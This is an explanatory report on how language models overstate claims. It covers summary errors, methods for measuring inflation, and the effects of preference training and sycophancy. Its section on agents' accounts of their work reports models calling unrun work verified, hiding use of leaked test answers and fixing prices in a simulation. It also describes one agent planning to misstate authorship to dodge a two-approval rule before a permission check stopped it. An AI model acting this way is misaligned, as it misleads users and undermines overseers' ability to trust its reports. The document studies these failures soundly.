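Sensor data leave obvious gaps, but models also add to court filings and news articles, which contain far more explanation. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. The tools had 10, 100 or 300 documents to work from.

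Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one error. The tools invented few names or numbers, although they fabricated several quotations. More often, they described a document in a way its text did not support, such as by claiming that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners". They also presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers as fact, an example of the loss of attribution described earlier.

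In one answer, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, but the document it cited contained no such claim. This motive makes the dispute easier to follow, but a journalist who printed it would be attributing a reason to Congress without evidence. Checking names and dates would not catch the error, so Hagar and colleagues advise journalists to check interpretations as carefully as facts.

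The error rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its citations, but two faulty answers out of 15 are too few to rule out luck. One person did all the coding, the study covered one topic, and the tools date from the summer of 2025. The study is more useful for the kinds of error it found than for its percentages, though Hagar and colleagues didn't count how often each kind occurred.

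### An agent's account of its own work

When an agent reports on its own work, the user often has no other record available. Anthropic looked for shortcomings in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5, mostly by having Claude read the transcripts and flag clear problems. According to the June card, in 41 cases (4.6%) the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 (1.8%) it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 3 it invented important details.

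Mythos 5 made one of the guesses while monitoring a software release. It reported "no error signal at all" after searching for only one type of error, but about 77,000 errors of another type had accumulated. Its first estimate of the number of affected requests was too low by a factor of about 20. Later it repeated another agent's claim that the release had caused an alert, without comparing the times. The alert had gone off three and a half minutes before the release went live.

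After the user corrected its account for the third time, the model acknowledged that the data had shown the true mechanism all along and that "my prose kept compressing away the load-bearing detail". The shorter account was easier to read but left out the fact that explained the incident.

In another session, the model changed a program that produced revenue reports and told the user it had "verified end-to-end" that the program worked. It had run several checks on the code but never the program itself, which failed as soon as the user tried it. In a third session, the model reported a security problem in which two stored credentials might be confused. It called the outcome "indeterminate", which suggests a test with varying results, but it had opened a test session and done nothing in it. When the user asked for proof, the model conceded that "we never looked".

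The counts are probably low, because Claude flagged only problems that were unambiguous and looked fixable, or that a competent employee would not have caused. Anthropic also described four sessions it considered typical, two of which included an overstatement. In one, the model presented a code change as verified, citing a run that predated some of the changes. Four sessions are too few to give a rate, and nearly all the examples involve engineering at one company. Outsiders can't read the transcripts, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* suggests that the card overstates how far its contents can be verified.

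In a more controlled test, models summarized transcripts of coding work with obvious failures, such as tests that did not pass. Claude models before Opus 4.8 omitted the failures more than half the time. Opus 4.8 did far better, and Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic had chosen transcripts in which an earlier model had misled the user, so models probably omit failures less often in normal use.

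### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that in automated tests the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But in everyday use inside the company, it still "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts" and exaggerates how complete its work is. The card gives no counts, so readers can't compare these findings with the 41 cases in June.

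Biology experts who tested the model noticed a change in its mistakes. It almost never invented citations, but it occasionally misrepresented what the cited papers had found. Anthropic notes that catching this requires familiarity with the field. A quick search can expose a fake reference, but it won't reveal that a real paper's findings have been misrepresented.

Version 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its system card on another biology exercise, in which the model cited papers with only "shallow contextual relevance" and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. These judgements come from a few exercises and don't establish a trend, but they are consistent with outright invention becoming rarer while overstatement persists.

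### Carelessness or concealment

Most of these cases can be explained without an intention to deceive. The model monitoring the release could have missed the other errors because it never searched for them, and it corrected itself once the user objected. Its remark about compressed prose doesn't settle whether it meant to deceive. The model wrote that remark after the user had found the fault, and an after-the-fact explanation can be as poorly founded as a story about why a student slept badly.

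Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between a model ignoring a mistake and missing it. It expects more capable models to miss less, so when they leave a mistake unmentioned, they are more likely to have ignored it. Anthropic therefore treats such lapses as possible alignment failures, meaning the model may not be doing what its developers intend. The argument is reasonable for a large, obvious error, but weaker for one the model would have found only by running another search.

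A few cases look more purposeful. In one of the same 886 uses, the model found that a code change needed two human approvals because an agent had written it. Following a note it had saved earlier, the model prepared to list the user as the author so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it. The transcript shows both the planned false statement and what the model stood to gain from it.

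Models can also write a justification for something they have already decided to do. Andon Labs, a testing company, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business in which only the most profitable agent would survive. The model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then fixed prices anyway and called it "market stabilization". Its reasoning shows it recognised the problem before choosing the kinder description.

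In another test, Claude models solved problems on Anthropic's systems where they could come across leaked answers. When the instructions described using a leak as cheating, all the models became less likely to say in their explanations that they had used one. Those explanations then described a different way of reaching the answer from the one the model had used. When asked, the models admitted using the leak in the vast majority of cases, and Anthropic found only a few, fairly harmless cases of models reasoning about how to hide it.

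So a model's account of its work can depend on how the truth would look, and carelessness alone doesn't explain that. It is unknown whether the same thing happens when a model writes "verified" or attributes a bad night to stress. Training may simply reward text that sounds finished. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during reckless or destructive actions and found signs that the model was aware it was doing something it shouldn't. A similar study could compare guesses that a model states as facts with facts it has checked, to see whether the model distinguishes the two as it writes.

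## How claim inflation is measured

Researchers measure claim inflation in five main ways, and these can give opposite verdicts on the same text. Suppose that a short report describes a study of a spelling app:

> In two schools, 90 pupils aged 11 to 13 used a spelling app for eight weeks, and 90 classmates did not. The app group gained 6 points more on a spelling test. Weaker spellers gained the most. Three months later, the two groups' scores were the same. The app may help pupils spell better in the short term.

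A language model summarises it:

> Pupils in two schools tried a spelling app, and their test scores rose more than their classmates' did. Weaker spellers gained the most. The app may help pupils spell better.

Each sentence of the summary is true to the report, and the "may" is still there. But the summary leaves out that the benefit had gone after three months, so a teacher who read only the summary might buy the app expecting a lasting gain.

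| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words | One text and a list of hedges or boosters | A rate, such as hedges per 100 words |
| Certainty classifier | One text | A certainty score |
| Checking small claims | A text, and a source or search engine | The share of claims with support |
| Comparing pairs | Two texts with the same content | The stronger of the two, or a tie |
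| Scoring against evidence | A claim and the evidence that bears on it | A degree of overstatement |

### Word counts and certainty scores

The simplest method is to count hedges, or to count boosters such as "definitely", which make a claim sound more certain. The spelling report has one hedge in 58 words (1.7 per 100) and the summary has one in 30 (3.3 per 100), so by this measure the summary is nearly twice as cautious as the report. A hedge count misses omitted results, wider scope and lost sample sizes.

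A certainty classifier is a small model trained on sentences that people have rated for certainty. It detects more than a fixed word list can, but it scores each text separately. Both the report and the summary end with the claim that the app "may help", so a classifier would probably give those sentences similar scores.

Classifiers' scores also have little room to rise, so the ones Belem and colleagues tested mostly missed strengthened findings. On a scale from −1 to 1, one classifier's score typically fell by 1.03 when a finding became weaker but rose by only 0.04 when it became stronger.

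A study that relies on such a classifier can therefore undercount inflation. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* used one as a partial measure of overclaiming because it lacked a dedicated measure. Across 15,000 answers from six models, the score for how certain an answer sounded was uncorrelated with the share of the answer's claims that had support.

### Checking small claims one by one

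Another kind of tool splits a text into small claims, each with a single piece of information, and looks for evidence for each one. A widely used version, FActScore, reports

score = supported claims / all claims

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes how later tools changed the steps. SAFE rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, then drops claims it classifies as irrelevant. Critics argued that this filtering also removed claims worth checking. VeriScore is designed to extract only claims that evidence could confirm.

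The spelling summary contains four small claims: pupils in two schools tried the app, their scores rose more than their classmates' did, weaker spellers gained the most, and the app may help pupils spell better. The report supports all four. The last claim passes even a strict check, because it holds even if the app may help only in the short term. The summary scores 4/4, although it omits the study's main limitation.

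*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the general point that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports. Scoring each claim separately doesn't account for what the text leaves out or how its claims fit together.

The order of true statements can also mislead. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had GPT-4o mini retell 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, keeping the events but changing their order. In their example, Amy's outing with John seems to provoke Mike's violence, although the violence came first.

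The researchers then tested whether checkers could tell faithful summaries from reordered ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. FActScore scored 50.45. The best method, in which GPT-4o mini judged the whole text at once, scored 64.23. The texts were stories, not research findings, and newer models would probably judge whole texts better. But a better model wouldn't fix a method that checks each claim separately.

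Splitting a sentence can create an overstatement. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a system that splits a claim further if it contains an adverbial clause, such as "if pupils practise daily". "The app helps if pupils practise daily" could then become "the app helps" and "pupils practise daily", which drops the condition. The system requires the split to keep every name, date and number, but a condition may contain none of these. None of the work that *SoK* covers has a criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

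Claimify, the tool in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), is designed to keep the context. It turns "John has called for peace" into a claim that adds, in square brackets, that John is a celebrity and that the peace is in the Middle East. The brackets mark what the tool inferred, which is less reliable than what was in the original sentence.

A tool that keeps only checkable claims will miss some overstatements. For example, it would discard "a revolutionary app", which is hard to confirm or refute, and the score would not change.

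### Rival abstracts from the same results

Comparing two texts directly avoids the classifiers' ceiling, as Belem and colleagues found with their pairwise judge, but the result depends on what the judge is asked. A judge would probably call a tie if asked which spelling text sounds more certain, but it should choose the summary if asked which text claims more for the app, because only the report limits the benefit to the short term.

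This method needs two texts with the same content, but a research paper normally has only one abstract. A bold abstract may reflect strong results or just a bold writer. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) separated these causes by having a language model write alternative abstracts.

One study sampled 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. GPT-4o mini extracted the methods, experiments and results from each. A model then wrote 30 abstracts from that material, each in the style of a different persona, such as "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" or the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Each abstract had to be within 15 words of the length of the original abstract. GPT-4o compared abstracts in pairs and chose the one with the stronger claims.

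The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from wins and losses. Each competitor has a strength π, and

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The score is the logarithm of strength, π. An abstract that scores one unit above a persona has about 2.7 times its strength and should win 73% of their comparisons. Comparisons between personas, on 20 papers per pair, first set the scale. Each real abstract was then compared with its own 30 rivals.

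The majority vote of people with computer science degrees matched the judge's choice in 88.4% of 69 comparisons. This agreement is strong, but the personas write in very different styles, so their abstracts are easier to tell apart than two versions of one sentence.

Average scores rose sharply after 2023. Among papers from 2024 and 2025, language models wrote an estimated 20.9% of the text in the tenth of abstracts with the strongest style, compared with 9.0% in the tenth with the weakest. Two-thirds of the personas also wrote in a stronger style than the human authors. Qiu and colleagues conclude that writing tools are driving the rise. However, researchers who like bold claims may also be quicker to use a model, which could explain some of the link.

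The researchers compared their rival-abstract score with a count of promotional words, a certainty classifier, and direct ratings of overclaiming on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the direct ratings were 2 or 3. Only the rival-abstract score consistently predicted both citations and media attention after the researchers controlled for reviewers' ratings, subfield and year. A one-unit increase in this score was associated with about 25 more citations.

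The score can predict attention without detecting overstatement. It compares how strongly an abstract is worded with how strongly a model would word one from the same results, and none of the 31 versions has to match the evidence. If all 30 model summaries of the spelling study left out the three-month result, a human summary that also left it out would look normal.

### Matching claims to evidence

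James and colleagues compared claims with evidence directly. Their RIGOURATE dataset covers 872 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. To limit the effect of disputes among reviewers, they kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. They used majority votes among eight language models to identify 10,641 sentences in the abstracts and introductions that made claims about the paper's own contribution.

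The same models then searched the rest of each paper for evidence. They selected supporting sentences by number, so they could not misquote them, and the five models that could read images also judged figures and tables. A majority vote again decided the result. In a manual check of 100 pairs of claims and evidence, the models were right more than 91% of the time.

James and colleagues also trained smaller models to do this search. The best one placed 48% of the supporting passages among its top 20, up from 41% before training. Claims in the test set averaged about 23 supporting passages, so a list of 20 often couldn't hold them all, but the search still missed many that would have fit.

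Each of the eight models read a claim with its evidence and scored it from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). It then scored the claim again with each peer review of the paper as added context. The reference score for a test claim is the average of all these scores.

Reading a review raised the score in 51% of cases and lowered it in 33%, with an average rise of only 0.028. Low scores mostly rose and high scores mostly fell. James and colleagues interpret this as reviews calibrating the models. But noisy scores tend to move towards the middle on a second measurement, so the reviews may not have caused all of the shift.

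Two evaluators with PhD-level knowledge of the field rated 30 claims on a five-point scale. The automatic scores, sorted into five bands, agreed fairly well with their ratings (the alpha of 0.62 mentioned earlier), though 30 claims is a small sample for a dataset of this size.

A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the reference scores, matched them better than any untrained model the team tried, with a concordance of 0.58 compared with 0.49 for the best untrained models. Concordance is 1 for perfect agreement, and it falls when scores are consistently too high or too low. Because the reference scores come from other models, this result shows that a small model can learn to reproduce those models' scores. The evidence that the scores are right is still the 30 human-rated claims.

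In a case study, the researchers took a claim from a team member's paper and varied its wording while keeping the evidence fixed. The trained model gave a score of 0.1 to a version that began "Our observations suggest", 0.6 to one with the words "consistent" and "clarifies", and 0.85 to one that began "We formally prove", although the evidence included no formal proof. This shows that the score responds to wording, but keeping the claim fixed and weakening the evidence would better test whether the model compares the claim with the evidence or mainly reacts to bold words.

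Words about probability, such as "will" and "guaranteed", became more common as overstatement increased, as did words about extent, such as "fully" and "completely", and precise or absolute numbers. Words that present a finding as evidence, such as "show" and "demonstrate", became slightly less common. Counting "demonstrate" as a booster may therefore penalise ordinary reporting of results. James and colleagues measured these patterns with one of the classifiers that Belem and colleagues found insensitive to strengthening, so the true differences could be larger.

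RIGOURATE could fail to detect the overstatement in the spelling summary. Its models collect evidence that supports a claim, because James and colleagues were interested in degrees of support and not in refutation. For "the app may help pupils spell better", they would find the six-point gain but could miss the three-month result, and the summary would then get a low overstatement score. SmoothScore also searches for contradictions and limits, so it should find that result and penalize the summary for dropping "in the short term".

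### Documents that disagree

FActScore can count a claim as supported if any document supports it, even when another document contradicts it. *ConflictScore* keeps the documents separate. A model splits a response into small claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The first of two measures is

CS-C = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

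The second, CS-R, is the average across all claims of

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

In the paper's worked example, a response makes six claims, and each has at least one supporting document, so its FActScore is a perfect 1.0. Four of the claims also have a contradicting document, so its CS-C is 4/6, or 0.67. Its CS-R is 0.38. Lower scores are better for both CS-C and CS-R.

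If the spelling report is the only source, CS-C is 0, because a conflict requires two documents. The report describes both the gain and its disappearance, but it gets only one label for each claim. Now suppose a second trial found no gain at all, and the labelling model counts this as contradicting the claim that the app may help. The other three claims are about the first study only, so one claim in four is in conflict and CS-C is 0.25. The conflicting claim's ratio is 1/2 and the others' are 0, so CS-R is 0.125.

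The labels are fairly reliable. On 2,293 items adapted from existing datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were real. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the datasets. Of the other 22, half involved a document with arguments on both sides, like the spelling report.

The overall score is harder to interpret. The researchers gave three models conflicting documents on 100 contested topics and asked for short reports. About half of the claims were in conflict, and instructions to hedge and acknowledge disagreement made little difference. With the most detailed instructions, Qwen3-32B's score got slightly worse, rising from 0.54 to 0.56.

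The researchers suggest this may be because the models responded with sentences like "A reports X; B reports Y". Such a sentence is balanced, but it splits into two claims, and both can count as conflicts. A high score can therefore mean that a report ignored a disagreement or that it described one carefully. ConflictScore also weights every document equally, so one unreliable web page can make a sound claim count as a conflict.

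The measure did better as feedback. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% after it was given the conflicts and answered again. With a prompt that encouraged attention to the evidence, the model reached 86.8%, but it answered only once, so part of the difference may come from the second attempt.

### Disagreement, taste and missing context

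People agree least when they compare texts meant to express equal certainty. Three members of Belem and colleagues' team judged 150 pairs of findings. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.74 on pairs with a deliberate change in certainty, but only 0.22 on pairs meant to be equal. A judge that sees changes in certainty where there are none will report inflation even in a perfect rewrite, so its error rate on unchanged pairs matters as much as its ability to spot real changes.

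Automatic judges also have preferences. ConflictScore favours one qualified sentence over two attributed ones, and a model trained on RIGOURATE inherits the preferences of the eight models that scored the claims. More detailed instructions may not help much, since Sarkar and colleagues cite evidence that even very detailed scoring rules bring model judges only slightly closer to human judgements.

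The choice of evidence can change the result too. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* ran two small-claim checkers on the same answers, one using survey papers and the other a web search. Their scores correlated at only 0.22, probably because the evidence differed. Suppose a later trial found that the spelling app had lasting benefits. A web search would then support a summary's claim of lasting benefits, but a comparison with the original report would still show that the summary had overstated the report's findings.

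A single distortion rate can make very different models look alike. If one model slightly strengthens 30 of 100 claims, and another weakens 25 and turns 5 tentative findings into established facts, both have a rate of 30%. But the first needs a small correction in one direction, while the second has a few serious errors that an average would hide.

### What a figure needs to state

Two rates of inflation are comparable only if their papers give enough detail:

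- The unit, such as a sentence, a small claim or a whole text, and how the count treats claims that the model left out.
- The evidence for comparison, whether that is the original sentence, the full paper, the cited documents or the web.
- The kinds of change that count, and how large a change must be.
- Separate rates for increases and decreases, and for slight and serious changes.
- The judge and its instructions, its agreement with people, and how often it reports a change where there is none.
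- The versions of the models and the prompts they received.
- The rate for human writers on the same material, using the same method.

In the news rewriting test by Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 increased the certainty of 49.6% of the findings and decreased the certainty of 25.2%, for a combined distortion rate of 74.8%.

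## How preference training and sycophancy favour stronger claims

Preference training could teach a model to strengthen claims without anyone intending it. If raters slightly favour answers that sound sure, the reward model learns that preference from their choices, and training then makes the language model more likely to give such answers. Researchers have tested parts of this process separately, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

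### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Suppose a user asks about the treatment in the first example, and a model drafts two answers. The careful answer is that a small study found slightly fewer cases among treated adults, so the treatment may help prevent the illness. The bold answer is that the treatment prevents the illness. A rater picks one, and the reward model is trained to predict that choice.

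A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which Qiu and colleagues used to rank abstracts, turns the difference between two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers adjust the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made.

Suppose a careful answer scores 1.0 for its content and a bold one scores 0.8, because some raters notice that the bold one claims too much. The careful answer then wins 55% of the time. If raters also find hedging a little tiresome, and the careful answer loses half a point for it, its score falls to 0.5 and it wins only 43% of the time. The raters still value accuracy, but the penalty for hedging is larger than the careful answer's 0.2-point lead.

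The next stage can magnify this difference. Developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, while a second penalty discourages it from straying far from how it wrote before. If β is the weight of that second penalty, the ideal result of training is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the model gave each answer half the time before preference training. Without the penalty on hedging, the careful answer leads by 0.2 points, so its odds become about 7.4 to 1 and the model gives it 88% of the time. With the penalty, the bold answer leads by 0.3 points, and the model gives the careful one only 5% of the time. The half-point penalty changes how often raters choose the careful answer by 12 percentage points, and how often the model gives it by 83. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and a real model has far more than two possible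 answers, but a small, consistent preference among raters can still greatly change how often the model gives an answer.

### The cost of a hedge

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how an open-source reward model scored replies to questions about capital cities. The replies used 30 common phrasings, such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for replies with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain it's", and −1.86 for hedged replies. By the formula above, a plain reply with the average score would beat an average hedged one more than 99% of the time.

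Because the researchers controlled the wording, this is good evidence that hedges lowered the scores. But the evidence comes from one reward model and one kind of question. A country's capital is a settled fact, so "I think" adds little to a correct answer, whereas "may" in a medical summary can be central to the study's message.

The researchers also examined four preference datasets used to train that reward model. Hedges such as "perhaps" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners such as "definitely" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. So the raters disliked hedges but showed no preference for strengtheners.

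That pattern fits the most common kind of strengthening in rewrites. When a model deletes "may" from "may prevent", it leaves a plain statement, the form that the reward model scored highest. Plain statements also sound sure to readers. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's answers. Participants were willing to rely on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with openings that expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

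The preference data don't show that raters rejected texts because of the hedges. A model may hedge more when it is less likely to be right, so the hedged answers may have been worse. The reward model's penalty for hedging also looks much larger than the difference in the data, although the comparison is rough because the texts in the datasets varied in many other ways.

Another comparison suggests that the habit begins in preference training. Two early versions of GPT-3, one with only pretraining and one that had also learned to imitate example answers, used more hedges than strengtheners on multiple-choice questions. A version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than hedges, and the Llama 2 models showed a similar contrast. However, developers can change several things between versions, and genre habits learned in pretraining could still explain why models drop some hedges when rewriting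 text. These models also date from 2023 or earlier, and the test covered answers to questions rather than summaries.

Overconfidence can also change how people read later hedges. In a 50-round trivia game, participants learned after each round whether they had been right to trust the system. When it made five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds, their accuracy in the later rounds was 86%, even though its wording by then reliably indicated whether to trust it. When it instead hedged five correct answers, their later accuracy was 98%. Most chatbot users don't get feedback this quickly, so their ratings are unlikely to penalise confident mistakes as well as these players could.

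### More convincing but no more correct

Comparing the same model before and after preference training is a stronger test of causation. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and one trained on ratings of arguments for this kind of question. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after the training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

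| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the errors had become harder to spot. The evaluators put in no less effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

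One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds. The original gave a vague argument about savings. The trained version added fabricated quotations with figures for the benefits to the British and Australian economies. An evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

The researchers also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the change and that training against a score isn't harmful in itself. Nobody had told the models to persuade, so this case differs from training aimed at persuasion.

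Wen and colleagues didn't measure how strongly the models stated their claims. Their trained model cherry-picked passages, invented evidence and made subtle causal errors, but the study doesn't report how often it did each. The evaluators also had only three minutes with a source passage of about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which was too little time to read it all carefully. Developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled in the same way and may conclude that the model has improved.

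### Vague wording can also increase

Preference training may also encourage hedging that has little to do with evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements made without regard for their truth. It proposes an index of a model's indifference to truth and distinguishes four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

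The study tested models on existing datasets and on 2,400 new scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. RLHF significantly increased bullshit. Asking a model to reason step by step also made some forms of it more common, particularly empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

Unverified claims resemble the guesses that models state as facts. Paltering is like the spelling summary that was accurate in every sentence but left out the three-month result. Weasel words, however, usually make a sentence sound less certain. They were the most common form in political contexts, where a phrase such as "some experts believe" commits the writer to very little and may offend nobody.

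Counting hedges can't show whether preference training has made a model more honest. "May" is informative if the evidence leaves a result in doubt, but a writer can also use it to avoid a clear answer that the evidence supports. If raters reward whatever is most agreeable to read, a model could learn to drop informative hedges in medicine and add evasive ones in politics.

### Training that weakens or reverses a source

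The best causal evidence on preference training and source reporting concerns changes in the other direction. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents. Both versions in a pair presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agreed with what models generally believe and the other contradicted it. The topics included health misinformation, social bias, mathematics and politics. A model that only reports its source should summarise both versions equally faithfully. The measure is

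faithfulness gap = faithful summaries of agreeable sources (%) − faithful summaries of disagreeable sources (%)

A summary still counted as faithful if the model reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer. It counted as unfaithful if, for example, the model changed "confirmed" to "alleges", inserted "falsely", or stated the opposite of the source without saying so.

Developers of two open model families had released versions from different stages of training, making it possible to see when the gap grew. In the first stage, a model imitates example answers. In the next, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

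| Model | Gap after imitation (percentage points) | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The kind of failure also changed after DPO. On safety topics, the larger Tulu model silently reversed 6.2% of the claims before DPO and 46.9% afterwards, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Readers can notice and question an added "allegedly", but they can't tell from a reversed conclusion that the claim was changed.

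To test the cause, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models. Leaving out the safety data improved faithfulness on safety topics by 2.2 percentage points after imitation and 7.5 after DPO. The overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points after DPO, partly because faithfulness on topics such as mathematics got slightly worse. In another experiment, they rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of disagreeable sources were the chosen answers, then repeated only the DPO stage. This halved the gap, from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

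The choice of preference pairs can change how faithfully a model reports a source. The experiment doesn't show that DPO is worse than other methods, because another method might have the same effect with the same pairs. Raters also don't seem simply to reward distortion. The Tulu reward model scored the faithful summary higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety topics, though a second way of forming the pairs gave a different result. On topics where the preference for faithfulness is weaker, other preferences may still outweigh it.

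The study provides little direct evidence about claim inflation. Its documents already stated their claims firmly, which left little to strengthen, and its list of failures has no category for summaries that sound more certain than their source. The results also depended on the setting. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37 to 46% of the time when asked directly, mostly because they hedged. Silent reversals almost disappeared, perhaps because the posts were less forceful than the invented studies.

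The gap also depended on whether the model had a confident belief. It was near zero on subjective topics, where the model usually had none. This may be why Belem and colleagues found almost no link between how much a model agreed with ordinary scientific findings and how it changed their certainty.

Newer and larger models were not more faithful. Within a model family, the gap tended to grow with size, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of any model under the plain prompt, at 32.3 points. But on safety topics, its most common failure was refusing the task, which a user can at least see.

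Prompting for faithfulness raised the overall rate by a median of 8.8 percentage points across fifteen models but made five of them less faithful. Without the prompt, Gemma 3 12B had often reported a disputed claim and added a disclaimer, which counted as faithful. Under the prompt, which prohibited adding any opinion or judgement, its faithfulness on social safety topics fell by 26.3 points.

Researchers could use rebuilt pairs to test directly for claim inflation. They could make the chosen summary keep the source's hedges and limits and the rejected one drop them, repeat the preference stage, and compare the two models' summaries of new papers. They could also reverse the pairs to see whether inflation rises. Zhou and colleagues suggest the simpler step of swapping some labels in existing datasets, but warn that this could introduce other biases. A model might learn to add "may" everywhere,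 so the test would need to include claims that deserve firm wording.

### When the model follows the user

Sycophancy and claim inflation can share a cause, because both can please a rater. But models can inflate claims even when the user has expressed no view for them to follow, which sycophancy requires. For example, models drop hedges when asked only to "paraphrase this sentence".

Sycophancy can weaken claims as well as strengthen them. If a user says that a treatment is a scam, a sycophantic model might play down the evidence for it. If the user is about to start the treatment and hopes it works, the model might turn "may help" into "helps". The user then has little reason to question the overstatement, because it matches what they hope is true.

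An OpenAI update in April 2025 made ChatGPT overly agreeable. In an explanation that Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's own diagnosis covers several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. The episode shows that a company can release a model with this problem even after testing it.

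A user may reveal a view without stating it in the request. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people to test how models respond when given more context about a user. The largest increases in excessive agreement came from memory profiles, which are stored summaries of information about a user. Such agreement rose by 45% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

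Part of the effect may not depend on who the user is. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added context was synthetic rather than a user's own. By contrast, models reflected a person's viewpoint more closely only when they could infer it accurately from the context. Calacci didn't measure how strongly models stated evidence, but the results mean that "summarise this trial" may not be a neutral request if the system remembers that the user has the illness.

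### Which sycophancy results still hold

Many well-known results on sycophancy come from older models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend for each finding, estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026, and called the finding "expired" if a fifth or less remained.

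By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. An expired effect can still be strong in an individual model, because the classification depends on the trend across all the models.

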